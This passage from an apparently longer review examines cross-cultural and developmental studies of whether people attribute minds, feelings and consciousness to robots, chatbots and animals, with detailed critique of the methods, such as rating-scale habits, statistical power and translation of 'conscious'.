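Japanese and American participants may also use rating scales differently. In Ikari and colleagues' survey, Japanese answers varied less than American ones on almost every measure, perhaps because Japanese respondents avoided the ends of the scale. Such a habit would pull high averages down and low averages up, which could explain part of Castelo and Sarvary's main result. In their second study, American comfort ranged from 3.34 to 8.35 and Japanese comfort only from 5.19 to 7.42, as we would expect if both groups felt the same but Japanese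 participants stayed closer to the middle. The same habit could also explain why Japanese participants gave robots less extreme ratings for having a soul.

The habit of choosing answers near the middle of the scale can't explain everything. It would shrink the effect of giving Pepper emotions but not reverse it. In Komatsu and colleagues' experiment, it would have brought the Japanese agency rating closer to the middle than the American one, but the Japanese rating of 7.28 was further away. The higher Japanese rating for experience, 3.45 against 2.17, is more doubtful because it was closer to the middle, which the habit could explain.

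Researchers can test for measurement invariance by fitting the model to several questions at once and checking whether the fit gets much worse when *a* and *b* are held equal across the two countries. They could also ask everyone to rate a toaster, a dog and a person along with the robot. If Japanese people placed the robot nearer to the dog and Americans placed it nearer to the toaster, a general habit of using the middle of the scale would be less likely to explain the difference.

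Measuring implicit responses would avoid some of the problems with words. Researchers could test whether Japanese and American adults follow the same robot's gaze equally often, or whether their judgments about its feelings converge when they have to answer quickly. If the fixed-tracker account is right, the countries should differ much less on these measures than on questionnaires. MacDorman and colleagues used implicit measures in 2009, but to study attitudes to robots, and someone can have a warm attitude to a machine without any impression that it has a mind.

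## Chatbot studies across several countries

Researchers who compare only Japan and the United States cannot tell which of the countries' many differences explains a difference in people's answers. Comparing more countries helps, because rival explanations then predict different patterns. Chatbot studies also avoid one problem with robot surveys, because people everywhere can talk to the same program instead of picturing different machines.

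Dreksler and colleagues report that some earlier studies found people in Eastern countries, such as China and Japan, more likely to attribute minds to machines than people in Western countries, such as the United States, Germany and Italy.

### Ten countries and one chatbot

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes. Two hundred participants lived in the United States and 100 in each of Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Brazil. The conversations took place between August and October 2024, in the participants' own languages, and covered everyday topics such as food. All participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, which the researchers had instructed not to claim a body, emotions or other human characteristics.

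Participants then rated the chatbot on ten five-point scales. Almost 68% chose one of the top two points for humanlike, 90% for intelligent, 78% for empathetic and 75% for conscious, but only 25% did so for machine-like.

The countries fell into two clusters on the scale from completely machine-like (1) to completely humanlike (5). People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave the chatbot an average of 3.98, while people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea gave it an average of 3.29. The researchers identified these clusters after seeing the results, and splitting any list of countries into high and low scorers will produce a gap. But if people in all ten countries had held the same opinion, samples of this size would typically have produced a gap of about 0.2 points, so the gap of 0.69 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

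Japan is in the lower cluster, while Brazil and Mexico, where most people are Christian, are in the upper one, so the clusters fit neither a divide between East and West nor the animism thesis. The four countries in the lower cluster are all wealthy. Japan and the United States are in the same cluster, but opinions in the two countries may still have differed, because there were too few participants to reliably detect a difference of less than about 0.3 points. The clusters also concern how humanlike the chatbot seemed, and people might give a high rating because it was chatty, without thinking that it had a mind.

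Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also looked at each country's cultural distance from the United States, a measure of how much two populations differ in their values and beliefs. People in more distant countries tended to find the chatbot more humanlike (correlation 0.52), but with only ten countries, this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.127). The data are compatible with anything from a weak negative link to a very strong positive one.

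Men and women gave similar ratings, as did heavy and light users of AI. In a United States survey, frequent ChatGPT users were more likely to think it conscious, but that survey did not ask how humanlike the chatbot was.

Ratings rose with age and then fell. If the researchers measured age in years, the age terms in their model are 0.058 × age − 0.0006 × age², which peaks at about age 48. On this estimate, people in their late 40s rated the chatbot about half a point higher than 20-year-olds did. The fall at older ages may partly reflect where the older participants lived, since Germany and Japan, both in the lower-rating cluster, have older populations than Nigeria or Egypt. The rise is harder to explain this way, because participants in countries with many young people mostly gave high ratings.

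### What people mean by "conscious"

Three-quarters of these participants called the chatbot conscious, yet the median American in Dreksler and colleagues' survey that year thought there was a 5% chance that any AI system could have experiences. The populations and questions differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the two answers do not express the same belief.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also asked people to describe, in their own words, what had made the chatbot seem human or not human. Few mentioned the qualities that most of them had endorsed on the rating scales:

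| Quality | Rated the chatbot as having it | Mentioned it in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 90% | 8.8% |
| Empathy | 78% | 5.5% |
| Consciousness | 75% | under 0.5% |

More often, they mentioned how the conversation flowed (32.1%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24.4%), how fast it replied (22.5%) and whether it seemed authentic (18.4%). The first three resemble contingency, which infants also respond to.

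The percentages are rough. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the answers using 38 labels, and two human coders who sorted a sample often disagreed (average kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Even so, sorting errors are unlikely to have made a common answer look like one that fewer than six people gave.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that a chatbot seems human because of how it writes and responds, not because people have the impression that it is conscious. They suggest that a questionnaire may prompt people to endorse traits they would not have brought up. That is plausible, but people can also hold a belief without mentioning it. Someone explaining why she thinks her neighbour is angry will mention the shouting, and a participant who believed that the chatbot was conscious might likewise have mentioned how well it followed the conversation,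 because that was her evidence.

In ordinary use, "conscious" can also mean awake, attentive or aware of what someone has just said. A chatbot that keeps track of a conversation about food may seem conscious in the last sense, even to a person who doubts that it feels anything.

In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Peters (2026) lists ten attitudes that a statement such as "ChatGPT is conscious" might express, several of which are not beliefs. People may give the answer they think is expected, especially if the media describe chatbots in psychological terms. When unsure, they may choose "conscious" because it sounds like a good thing to be. They may be imagining that the chatbot is conscious, as people do with cartoon characters. Or they may accept the claim as a precaution, in case it is true. Peters sets aside respondents who misunderstood the question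 or weren't paying attention.

According to Peters, people who believe that a chatbot is conscious will treat this as true when they reason and make decisions about other things. A five-point rating can't show whether they do. Researchers could also ask follow-up questions, such as whether it would be wrong to delete the chatbot and why, or check whether people change their rating after hearing a counterargument.

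### Making the chatbot more human

In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the chatbot itself. They recruited 400 people in each of six countries (the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil) and randomly assigned each person to one of four versions.

The versions differed in design and sociability. The more humanlike design had a human emoji, a name such as Alex, casual language, and replies that varied in length and speed. The plain design had a robot emoji and gave quick, neutral replies. The sociable chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the less sociable one kept to facts and the task.

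People rated the version with both humanlike features 0.39 points more humanlike than the plainest version. Humanlike design alone added 0.20 points and sociability alone added 0.18, so the combined effect was about the sum of the two.

Seven of the ten ratings increased, including those for feelings, warmth and having a soul. The ratings for intelligence, competence and consciousness did not. Because consciousness ratings followed the same pattern as ratings of mental ability, many participants may have understood "conscious" as closer to agency than to experience. However, consciousness ratings may already have been so high that they had little room to rise.

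The version with both features seemed reliably more humanlike than the plainest one in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues write in their summary that the changes reliably increased anthropomorphism in all the countries, but these results do not support that claim.

If the same cues really had more effect in some countries than in others, that would be some of the best evidence for recalibration, but each version had only about 100 users per country. Even if the true effect were 0.39 points everywhere, it would reach statistical significance in a given country only about 60% of the time, so three or four significant results out of six would be normal. The researchers could have shown that the effect differed between two countries only if the gap were nearly half a point, which is larger than the average effect.

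The results for trust and engagement also varied by country. In Brazil, humanlike versions made people more inclined to use the chatbot again, see it as a friend and say they trusted it. In Japan, the humanlike design without the added sociability had the opposite effect on all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues present these findings as exploratory. They estimated 108 effects (six outcomes, six countries and three versions), of which about five would be significant by chance alone. These outcomes are also weak evidence about whether people attribute minds to chatbots.

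### Heritage and birthplace

Japanese people seem to anthropomorphize chatbots more than Americans do when judging them in general, without first talking to one. Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine reported this in 2025 in *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots*, published in the *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology*. According to Setionago's summary, *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* (2025), their first study surveyed 675 university students of East Asian or European heritage in Canada, and their second surveyed 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States.

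Participants imagined a conversation with a chatbot and predicted how much they would enjoy it. They also said how they would feel if someone else formed a social bond with one. In the first study, conducted in Canada, students of East Asian heritage were less uncomfortable with such bonds than students of European heritage. In the second study, Chinese and Japanese adults were more positive about talking with chatbots than American adults were. Chinese participants anthropomorphized technology the most, followed by the Japanese and then the Americans.

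Folk and colleagues think that anthropomorphism helps explain the difference in attitudes. They suggest that growing up in East Asia makes people more inclined to see human qualities in technology, which makes talking to a chatbot more appealing. The surveys fit this explanation, but they measured anthropomorphism and attitudes at the same time, so liking the idea of talking to a chatbot may also lead people to describe it in more human terms.

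Folk and colleagues link the differences to historically animistic religions. That does not explain why Chinese participants scored higher than Japanese ones, since Japan is the usual example of an animistic culture.

Comparing students by birthplace gives more evidence about learning. Among the Canadian students of East Asian heritage, those born outside Canada expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than those born in Canada did. Both groups had East Asian ancestry, so ancestry alone can't explain the difference. It probably comes from something about where they grew up, which parents may not fully pass on after moving to another country.

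The birthplace result may have other explanations. Some of the students born abroad may have come to Canada without their families, and people who want company may find a chatbot more attractive. Others may already have used social chatbots, which have millions of users in East Asia. It would help to know how old the students were when they arrived. If they learned their attitudes in childhood, those who moved at 15 should differ from Canadian-born students more than those who moved at 2. The result also concerns how much students expected to enjoy a conversation, and a defender of the fixed tracker can accept that people learn what to enjoy.

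### What AI is now and what it could become

Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative AI could be "at its full potential". None of these ratings measured whether people think AI can be conscious or feel anything. Warmth and sincerity come closest, but a person might call a voice assistant warm just because of its manner.

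The countries differed far more than chance would explain. To show this, Dong and colleagues created 20 imaginary countries by drawing answers at random from everyone in the survey. The averages for the imaginary countries had a standard deviation of about 1 to 2 points, depending on the trait, compared with about 6 to 11 points for the real countries.

These differences may have little to do with how people see today's machines, because someone who thinks current AI has no mind may still expect engineers to build one that does. The researchers mainly wanted to explain fear of AI in six jobs, such as judge, doctor and care worker. They found that a country's level of fear was not reliably related to its religiosity, wealth or progress in AI. This doesn't rule out religion as an influence on mind attribution, because the religiosity measure captures how religious people are and not whether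 they hold specific beliefs such as animism. Also, people's ratings of AI's potential did not by themselves predict how much they feared it.

*Cross-cultural perceptions of AI*, a conference talk, reports results from 2,470 people in Australia, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, who answered more direct questions about AI minds, both now and in the future. People who attributed more agency or more experience to AI were also more likely to think it conscious. Experience was the stronger predictor for current AI, and agency was stronger for future AI.

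This complicates the interpretation of "conscious" as mental ability, because these participants seem to have tied the word more closely to feeling when they judged current AI. In the six-country experiment, a chatbot that seemed to have more feelings did not seem more conscious. Both findings can be true, because the first concerns differences between people and the second concerns the effect of changing a chatbot. Someone who thinks AI can feel may also call it conscious, even if making a chatbot friendlier would not change her mind about whether it is conscious.

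The five countries differed in how conscious people thought AI was at the time, but their expectations for the future were more alike. This suggests that people disagree more about how far AI has already come than about whether a machine could ever be conscious. It could also mean that people everywhere are unsure about the future and give similar, cautious answers.

### Explanations other than religion

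Experience with machines is an alternative explanation to religion, but researchers have used it to explain opposite results. Folk and colleagues suggest that repeated contact with social chatbots may make East Asians more accepting of them, though it did not fully account for the differences they found. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese people's familiarity with humanlike machines may raise their expectations, so that a chatbot with a name and emojis seems fake. Both could be right if contact first makes chatbots seem normal and later makes people more critical. But the explanation can fit either result unless researchers have a measure of experience that predicts which one will occur.

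People who had used AI less did not reliably rate the chatbot as more humanlike, as they should have if its novelty made it seem human. This is fairly good evidence that novelty isn't the main reason the chatbot seemed most humanlike in the poorer countries, where fewer people may have talked to one before. It is weaker evidence about the effect of broader experience, such as dealing with automated phone lines or growing up with robots on television.

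Language affects both the conversation with the chatbot and how participants understand the questions. GPT-4o may write more naturally in some languages than in others, and participants mentioned the flow of conversation more than anything else. *When AI feels more human*, a study of Turkish users of ChatGPT, reports that language choice influenced how strongly they anthropomorphized it. The word "conscious" is hard to translate. The Spanish *conciencia* and the Portuguese *consciência* can mean either consciousness or conscience, so a question about one may make participants think of the other.

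Translation can't explain all the differences between countries. Nigerians and Americans both talked to the chatbot and answered the questions in English, but they ended up in different clusters. Many Nigerians speak another language at home, however, and may not have interpreted every word as Americans did.

Measurement invariance is a problem here too, because people in countries such as Brazil and Egypt may simply favour high numbers. Dong and colleagues note that researchers can convert these ratings into ranks. Ranks show whether a person thinks AI could be more intelligent than warm, for example, and they stay the same if that person adds 20 points to every rating. Experiments that compare versions of a chatbot within one country have a similar advantage, because users of every version share the same rating habits. Those habits can still distort the results if ratings are close to the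 top of the scale.

Finally, online surveys represent some countries' populations better than others. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues and Dong and colleagues recruited through commercial panels and describe their samples as nationally representative, in Dong and colleagues' case by age and gender. But panels include only people who are online and willing to take surveys. This excludes few people in the United States or Germany but many in Nigeria or India, where those who remain may be unusually keen on technology. Indian participants in the ten-country experiment also had to answer in Hindi, which excluded many other Indians.

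Attention checks may have made the samples more selective. In the ten-country experiment, the researchers excluded 481 people for inattention or poor-quality answers and kept 1,100. If more people failed these checks in some countries than in others, the remaining participants may differ between countries for reasons unrelated to culture. The experiment did not include China because the researchers could not connect to GPT-4o from there. In Folk and colleagues' surveys, the Chinese participants anthropomorphized technology the most.

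## Studies that vary age and culture together

Studies that vary age and culture together can test whether children in different countries start with similar judgments about machine minds. Comparing adults in two countries shows only how adults' judgments differ, and comparing ages in one country shows only how children's judgments change there. If people learn from those around them which things have minds, young children should answer similarly everywhere, because they have had little time to learn, and their answers should diverge as they grow up. If the judgment comes from a mind-detecting mechanism that all people share, answers should be similar across countries at every age.

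Suppose researchers ask people in two countries whether a robot can feel, on a scale from 0 to 3. These invented averages show three possible outcomes:

| | Country A, age 4 | Country B, age 4 | Country A, adults | Country B, adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The countries move apart | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| They stay alike | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| They differ by the same amount throughout | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

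A survey of adults alone can't show whether two countries' judgments move apart with age or differ by the same amount at every age. To tell these cases apart, researchers need the interaction, which is the change with age in country A minus the change with age in country B. The interaction is (0.3 − 1.8) − (0.8 − 1.8) = −0.5 when the countries move apart, and zero in the other two cases.

The interaction also removes one problem with translated questions. If a translation raises every answer in country B by half a point, the half point cancels out when children there are compared with adults. It doesn't cancel out if children and adults in country B understand the word differently, or if adults' ratings are already at the bottom of the scale.

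### Where people place emotions

In 2021, the psychologist Kara Weisman and colleagues published a study of 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. They asked simple questions, such as whether beetles get hungry, remember things or feel love. They also asked about a rock, a cell phone, a child and a ghost, among other things, according to UMass Amherst, where one of the researchers works. Sloat says in *The psychological concept that may change how you process your emotions* that the team approached adults in public places, such as a bus station, and found most of the children through elementary schools.

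Like Gray and colleagues, the researchers looked for abilities that rose and fell together in people's answers, using exploratory factor analysis. Among US adults, the abilities formed three clusters. "Body" contained sensations such as hunger and pain, "heart" contained emotions and social abilities such as sadness and pride, and "mind" contained abilities such as remembering.

In all five countries, children and adults separated thinking from bodily sensation. Adults in Thailand and China also had a separate cluster for emotions, but adults in Ghana and Vanuatu did not. In Ghana, love and pride clustered more with thinking, while in Vanuatu, pride clustered with bodily sensation and happiness with thinking.

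Children resembled the adults around them most in how they separated mind from body, and least in where they placed emotions. The placement of emotions also varied most between countries. Both differences are what we would expect if children learn how to think about emotions from their own society. The researchers concluded that children may be predisposed to distinguish thinking from bodily experience but have to learn the social and moral value of each part of mental life.

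The evidence for a predisposition is weaker than the evidence for learning. The youngest children were 6, old enough in any of these countries to have heard a lot about what people, animals and perhaps ghosts can do. Because bodies get hungry everywhere, children could have learned the same distinction in each country.

The variation does not simply follow religion. *To Believe Is Not to Think*, which reports other research from the same project, describes its participants as overwhelmingly Christian in Ghana and Vanuatu, Buddhist in Thailand, unaffiliated in China, and mainly Christian or unaffiliated in the United States. If the two sets of samples were similar, Thai Buddhists grouped emotions more like Americans than like Ghanaian Christians.

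The number of clusters is also uncertain. Malle (2021), commenting on the research, welcomes the evidence from beyond Western populations but warns against treating the three clusters as the definitive dimensions. The researchers asked about 23 capacities, and a factor analysis can only group the capacities included in the study. Participants' unfamiliarity with questionnaires could also make the clusters less distinct. *The Minds of God(s) and Humans* found weaker links between capacities in Fiji than in North America, and suggests that Fijians either had less practice with rating scales or connect the capacities less closely.

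These clusters show which abilities people think go together, but not how much of each ability they attribute to a particular thing. If everyone in Ghana rated a cell phone one point higher on every question, the correlations within Ghana would stay the same. The clusters therefore can't show whether Ghanaian children attribute more of a mind to a phone than American children do.

These findings show a risk in comparing countries on a single score for experience, which usually averages hunger and pain with happiness and sadness. Ghanaian adults seem to regard some emotions as closer to thinking, so a Ghanaian who says that a robot can feel proud may mean something closer to "it can think" than to "it can suffer". In Flanagan and colleagues' interviews, American children's answers about whether Alexa could get upset similarly clustered with their answers about whether it could think.

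### Animals in 33 communities

Neldner, Maurits and colleagues (2026), in *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind*, asked about levels, but only for animals. Local collaborators interviewed 1,025 children and adolescents aged 4 to 17 and 190 adults in 33 urban and rural communities. They asked whether animals have thoughts and whether they have feelings. They then asked anyone who said yes whether animals think (or feel) like humans or differently. People answered in their own words, and trained coders sorted the answers.

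The researchers' statistical model gives these probabilities for a child of 10.8 years, the average age:

| | Thoughts | Feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Animals have them | 88% | 97% |
| They are the same as humans' | 9% | 65% |
| They are partly the same | 13% | 18% |
| They are different | 78% | 17% |

In 31 of the 33 communities, children's most probable answer was that animals think differently from humans. The exceptions were one rural community in Congo and one in Colombia. Answers did not change overall with age, and most adults agreed with the children. Because the communities included ones in Japan, India and Indonesia, these results count against a strong version of the animism thesis, in which only Western traditions teach people to see human thought as special.

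But anthropocentrism means ranking humans above other animals, and people can call animals different without ranking them lower. A 16-year-old in Zambia said animals are different because "they don't speak our language", then added that they probably understand. The coders also agreed less on answers about likeness (0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on answers about whether animals have thoughts or feelings (0.95).

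People disagreed more about whether animals *feel* like humans. Children were more likely to answer "different" than "same" in only six communities, and by small margins. Adults leaned towards "same" in 11 communities and "different" in 10. These results only suggest that communities may diverge with age, because the researchers aimed for no more than 10 adults in each community and interviewed none in some countries.

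On the simpler question of whether animals have thoughts at all, communities' answers became more alike with age. The estimated chance that a 4-year-old would say yes ranged from 4% in a rural Indonesian community to 89% in rural communities in China and Colombia. Among adults, it was at least 83% in every community. These results don't fit a shared detector, which should have made the youngest children the most alike, or separate cultural teaching, which should have made adults the least alike. Perhaps children everywhere learn much the same things about animals, because animals everywhere flee, remember and search. Older children may also find it easier to answer a general question about "animals", which could mean anything from a chimpanzee to a worm.

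The estimates for individual communities are not fully independent. Each community had about 31 children on average, whose ages spanned 14 years, so each had only a few 4-year-olds. The model therefore estimated each community's answers partly from the other communities' answers. Neldner and colleagues mention this pooling as a way to handle small samples, but it also makes the estimates more alike, so some of the uniformity comes from the method.

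Two smaller findings suggest that where people live might matter. Urban children were more likely than rural children to say that animals have thoughts, but among adults, rural people were slightly more likely to say so. The researchers suggest that city children see more talking animals in the media, or that rural children keep an emotional distance from animals that are dangerous or that they eat, but they didn't measure either. The reversal could also be generational, since today's urban adults grew up with different media.

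The other finding comes from the Hai//om, a forager community in Namibia. The model estimated a 70% chance that a 17-year-old there would say that animals have no thoughts, while Hai//om adults answered like adults elsewhere. Neldner and colleagues suspect that the finding reflects a norm that people cannot know what goes on in another's mind. Such a norm would also make people reluctant to say that a robot thinks, even if it seemed to them that it did.

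### What carries over to machines

People readily agree that animals have feelings but deny that animals think as we do, whereas adults often accept that a robot can think or plan but deny that it can feel. As children get older, they attribute more mind to animals but usually less to machines. Severson and Woodard describe a similar contrast in earlier research, where 9-year-olds anthropomorphized animals more than 5-year-olds did but showed no reliable difference for technology and inanimate nature. Those studies may have been too small to detect a modest decline. Still, children seem to come to treat different kinds of thing differently, rather than simply losing a general habit of seeing minds.

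The near-universal answer about whether animals think is harder to extend to robots. Every child in the 33 communities could have known animals, as generations of adults had before them, but children's contact with robots varies greatly. If a child in Osaka and a child in rural Congo disagree about whether a robot thinks, the difference could come from cultural animism or just from whether each child has ever encountered a machine that answers.

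In *Extraordinary entities*, Weisman (2022) reviews research on robots. Most of the studies she cites found that only very young children are unsure whether robots are living creatures, and that people of all ages are comfortable treating robots as things that plan and remember. The findings on emotions and relationships are mixed, and she thinks age, culture and historical period are especially likely to influence these judgments. She and her colleagues likewise found in five countries that emotions were the least settled part of people's idea of a mind.

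Weisman also doubts that robots are the first things to fall between living and non-living. Young children find plants hard to classify, and spirits can have thoughts and social ties without a biological body. If she is right, a child who grows up hearing about spirits may already be familiar with the idea of a mind without a living body, so a talking machine may surprise that child less. Nobody seems to have tested this.

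### Japanese children and robots

*Preschoolers' and Adults' Animism Tendencies Toward a Humanoid Robot* (Okanda, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2021) compared 3-year-olds, 5-year-olds and adults in Japan before and after they interacted with a robot. The researchers distinguished what they called animism errors, in which people say that a robot has biological properties as well as psychological and perceptual ones, from "agentic animism". In agentic animism, people say that the robot can perceive or has psychological properties, but treat it as an artifact and deny that it has biological ones.

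Three-year-olds made animism errors, attributing biological properties to the robot, but did so less often after meeting it. Five-year-olds and adults did not make these errors before or after the meeting. Five-year-olds attributed more perceptual abilities to the robot after meeting it, and adults showed a weaker tendency in the same direction. Hearing the questions a second time may also have affected the answers.

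The change in biological judgments between 3 and 5 does not seem specific to Japan. In interviews by Kim and colleagues, most Korean 3-year-olds made the same errors. For *Preschoolers' anthropomorphizing of robots*, Goldman, Baumann and Poulin-Dubois (2023) asked 3- and 5-year-olds in Canada whether various things had biological or mechanical parts inside. Both ages answered correctly for an animal and an ordinary artifact, but 3-year-olds seemed confused about robots. These studies used different robots and questions, so they support only a rough similarity across countries.

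A second Japanese study suggests that children's judgments about minds become more selective over the same two years. In *Children's animistic beliefs toward a humanoid robot and other objects*, Taniguchi and Okanda (2024) watched how 3- and 5-year-olds treated a robot and other objects, some with faces and some without. Most 5-year-olds treated the robot gently and tended to say that it had psychological characteristics. They distinguished it from the other objects, even those with faces. Three-year-olds were neither gentle nor rough with the objects. They tended to say that the objects had psychological and perceptual properties, and that it was all right to hit them.

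Taniguchi and Okanda see a mismatch between what 3-year-olds believe and how they behave. But young children tend to say yes to questions, which could explain both answers. In that case, the answers would be weak evidence of what the children thought of the robot.

At least one study directly compares Japanese children with children elsewhere, but it is about ownership. *The role of social eye-gaze in children's and adults' ownership attributions* reports three experiments with 4-year-olds in China, Japan and the United Kingdom and adults in Japan and the United Kingdom. Participants watched videos in which people and robots possessed or made objects. The rules for deciding who owned what varied between cultures, but children and adults applied the same rules to robots as to humans, whether or not the robot exchanged glances with a person. They attributed ownership even to a pair of self-propelled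 robot arms.

Culture therefore affected which rule people used but not whether they extended it to a robot. This is a useful precedent for judgments about minds, because societies might likewise teach different ideas about feelings, which children then apply to anything that seems to act. But owning something does not require a mind, since a company or a museum can own a painting.

### Whether the decline with age is the same everywhere

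For biological properties, Japanese children seem to follow much the same path as children in Korea and Canada. It is unclear whether the same is true for thoughts and feelings, because Okanda and colleagues had no group between age 5 and adulthood. Most of the decline in the American interviews, and in those by Manzi and colleagues in Italy, came after age 5.

In some surveys, Japanese adults rate robots higher on mind, consciousness and feeling than American adults do. This could be because Japanese children's ratings fall less as they grow up, or because their ratings start higher and fall just as far. As the invented figures at the start show, surveys of adults can't show which explanation is right.

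Most studies have examined age or culture, but not both. Dreksler and colleagues, in their summary of who attributes minds to machines, cite four studies on the effect of age and three on differences between Eastern and Western countries, with no study in both lists. None of the research described here compares how children of several ages in several countries judge what the same robot can think and feel. Older comparisons of childhood animism may be relevant, but a study of whether children call the sun alive would not establish how they judge a machine that talks.

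### A comparison that could separate the accounts

To fill the gap, researchers would need to test adults and children aged about 3, 5, 8 and 12 in several countries. They should choose countries that let them separate the effects of cultural animism from those of contact with machines, such as one with a strong animist tradition but few robots and another with many robots but no such tradition. Japan has both, so studying it alone would not separate the two effects.

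Every participant would meet the same robot, responding in the same way in their own language, and a second machine unfamiliar in every country. They would also judge a person, a dog and a toaster. Questions about hunger, happiness and planning should stay separate, because Weisman and colleagues' results give no reason to assume that they belong together everywhere. *Charting a middle course* warns that researchers who ignore culture can't tell when a method fails to measure what they intended. Having community members ask open questions, as Neldner and colleagues did, would help, especially where people rarely use rating scales.

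The researchers would also measure an implicit response, such as how often people follow the robot's gaze when it has or has not responded to them. If answers differed more between countries at older ages while gaze following stayed similar, the results would fit the fixed-tracker account well, and local customs would explain the differences in what people say. If gaze following also diverged, including with the unfamiliar machine, recalibration would be the better explanation. If both measures stayed similar across countries with very different traditions and machines, there would be little variation to attribute to cultural teaching.

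Differences between countries that already existed at age 3 would be harder to interpret, because they could reflect very early learning or a task that worked better in one country than another. Results for the person and the dog would help distinguish these explanations, since a faulty task should distort those results too.

A gap between countries that appeared only among adults might reflect the machines their generation grew up with. To test this, researchers could also follow the same children in each country from age 3 to 12 and record which machines they encountered.

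## Whether the variation shows that mind attribution is learned

Judgments about machine minds differ clearly by age and less consistently by country. It is tempting to conclude that people learn to attribute minds. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. People's judgments about whether machines have minds vary with age and culture.
2. If those judgments came from a fixed tracker, they would not vary in this way.
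3. So people learn the capacity to attribute minds.

Reinecke and colleagues make a more limited claim, that disagreement between children and adults about the moral standing of artificial minds would suggest that such beliefs are malleable and learned as people grow up. But learning a belief about robots is different from learning to attribute minds at all. For example, someone who learns that coral is an animal already has the concept of an animal.

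### How a fixed tracker could still allow variation

Step 2 assumes that the tracker alone determines what people say. But a detector can respond identically in everyone while people learn to treat its response differently. Suppose that a robot gives everyone an impression of feeling worth 2 points on a scale from 0 to 3, and that people then subtract whatever they have learned to discount for machines:

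rating = impression − discount

If the tracker produces the same 2-point impression in a 4-year-old and an adult, but the child discounts it by 0.2 points and the adult by 1.7, their ratings will be 1.8 and 0.3. An interviewer hears only the ratings, so she can't tell whether the impressions or the discounts differ.

Step 2 can also fail because an evolved system may take some of its settings from its surroundings. Sperber and Hirschfeld, in *The cognitive foundations of cultural stability and diversity*, give imprinting in geese as an example of an evolved mechanism that involves learning. A gosling becomes attached to something it sees soon after hatching, which is usually its mother but can be a person. Goslings raised differently therefore follow different things, although none of them had to learn to imprint.

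If human infants similarly learn from early experience which kinds of things have minds, people in different places could differ even in their implicit responses. This would be recalibration by a learning system that had itself evolved. Evidence that experience changes these responses therefore suggests that the tracker isn't fixed, but it could still have evolved.

### An evolved agency detector

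Guthrie (1993), in *Faces in the Clouds*, applies the reasoning about the boulder and the bear to anthropomorphism in general. He thinks people anthropomorphize involuntarily and that other animals do something similar, as when a cat mistakes a fluttering leaf for prey.

Guthrie gives an example from the evening his publisher accepted the book. He and a friend were walking under umbrellas in heavy rain when water hit their legs from the side. He felt indignant at the unfairness, then saw that the water came from a lawn sprinkler. Although he had just finished writing a theory of such reactions, he still had one. Guthrie also says that people later judge many of these interpretations to be mistaken, so his theory leaves room for a learned correction.

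Justin Barrett makes the two stages explicit. Vridar's *gods 4 an anthropology of religion perspective why people believe in gods* (2020), a blog post about Barrett's theory, describes a sword that falls in a castle. When there is no visible agent, the agency detector produces a "non-reflective" belief that something unseen moved the sword. Someone who has heard that ghosts haunt the castle can easily turn this into a considered, or "reflective", belief in a ghost. A robot might likewise give everyone the same non-reflective impression, while what people have heard about machines determines their considered view.

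Some evidence suggests that people can hold beliefs at two levels. *Cognitive Science of Religion* describes experiments in the United States and India in which adults gave theologically correct answers when researchers asked them about a god. When a task made them use their idea of the god on the spot, they relied on a markedly different one. These experiments concerned gods rather than machines, but they show that the belief a person states can differ greatly from the one they use.

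The main objection is that nobody has shown that the detector produces false alarms as readily as Barrett's theory requires. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, find no evidence of this in almost 30 years of research. When cues are ambiguous, people tend to assume that there is no agent. They do see faces in objects, but correct the mistake within about a quarter of a second. Removing a single cue from an animation of moving shapes can stop viewers from seeing agents. Some researchers have found a link between detecting agents and believing in the supernatural, but later evidence suggests that the belief leads to the detection. Studies have also looked for an effect of agency detection on general beliefs, and *Seeking the Supernatural* describes their results as unimpressive.

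This is a serious problem for Barrett's explanation of religion, but a smaller one for the idea that people have a fixed mechanism for detecting minds in machines. Willard and Russell-Wilks accept that people, including infants, detect agents quickly and easily. A talking robot is also much less ambiguous than a rustle in the bushes, because its designers have given it several agency cues at once. Even a cautious detector might respond to it.

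Willard and Russell-Wilks propose that people deliberately reason about minds when something important needs explaining and no simpler explanation is available. On this view, people should attribute less mind to machines as they learn how machines work, which fits the decline with age. The view fits less well with the finding that 12-month-olds follow the turn of a beeping furry object, since they don't seem to be working out an explanation. Willard and Russell-Wilks could reply that these infants detected an agent without attributing thoughts to it.

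### A skill inherited through culture

In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2019) compares reading minds with reading print. Researchers have taken specialised brain areas and the heritability of autism as signs that mind-reading is an instinct. Heyes points out that skilled readers of print also have specialised brain areas and that genes contribute to dyslexia, but nobody thinks reading print is an instinct. People invented writing only 5,000 to 6,000 years ago, too recently for humans to have evolved a special mechanism for it.

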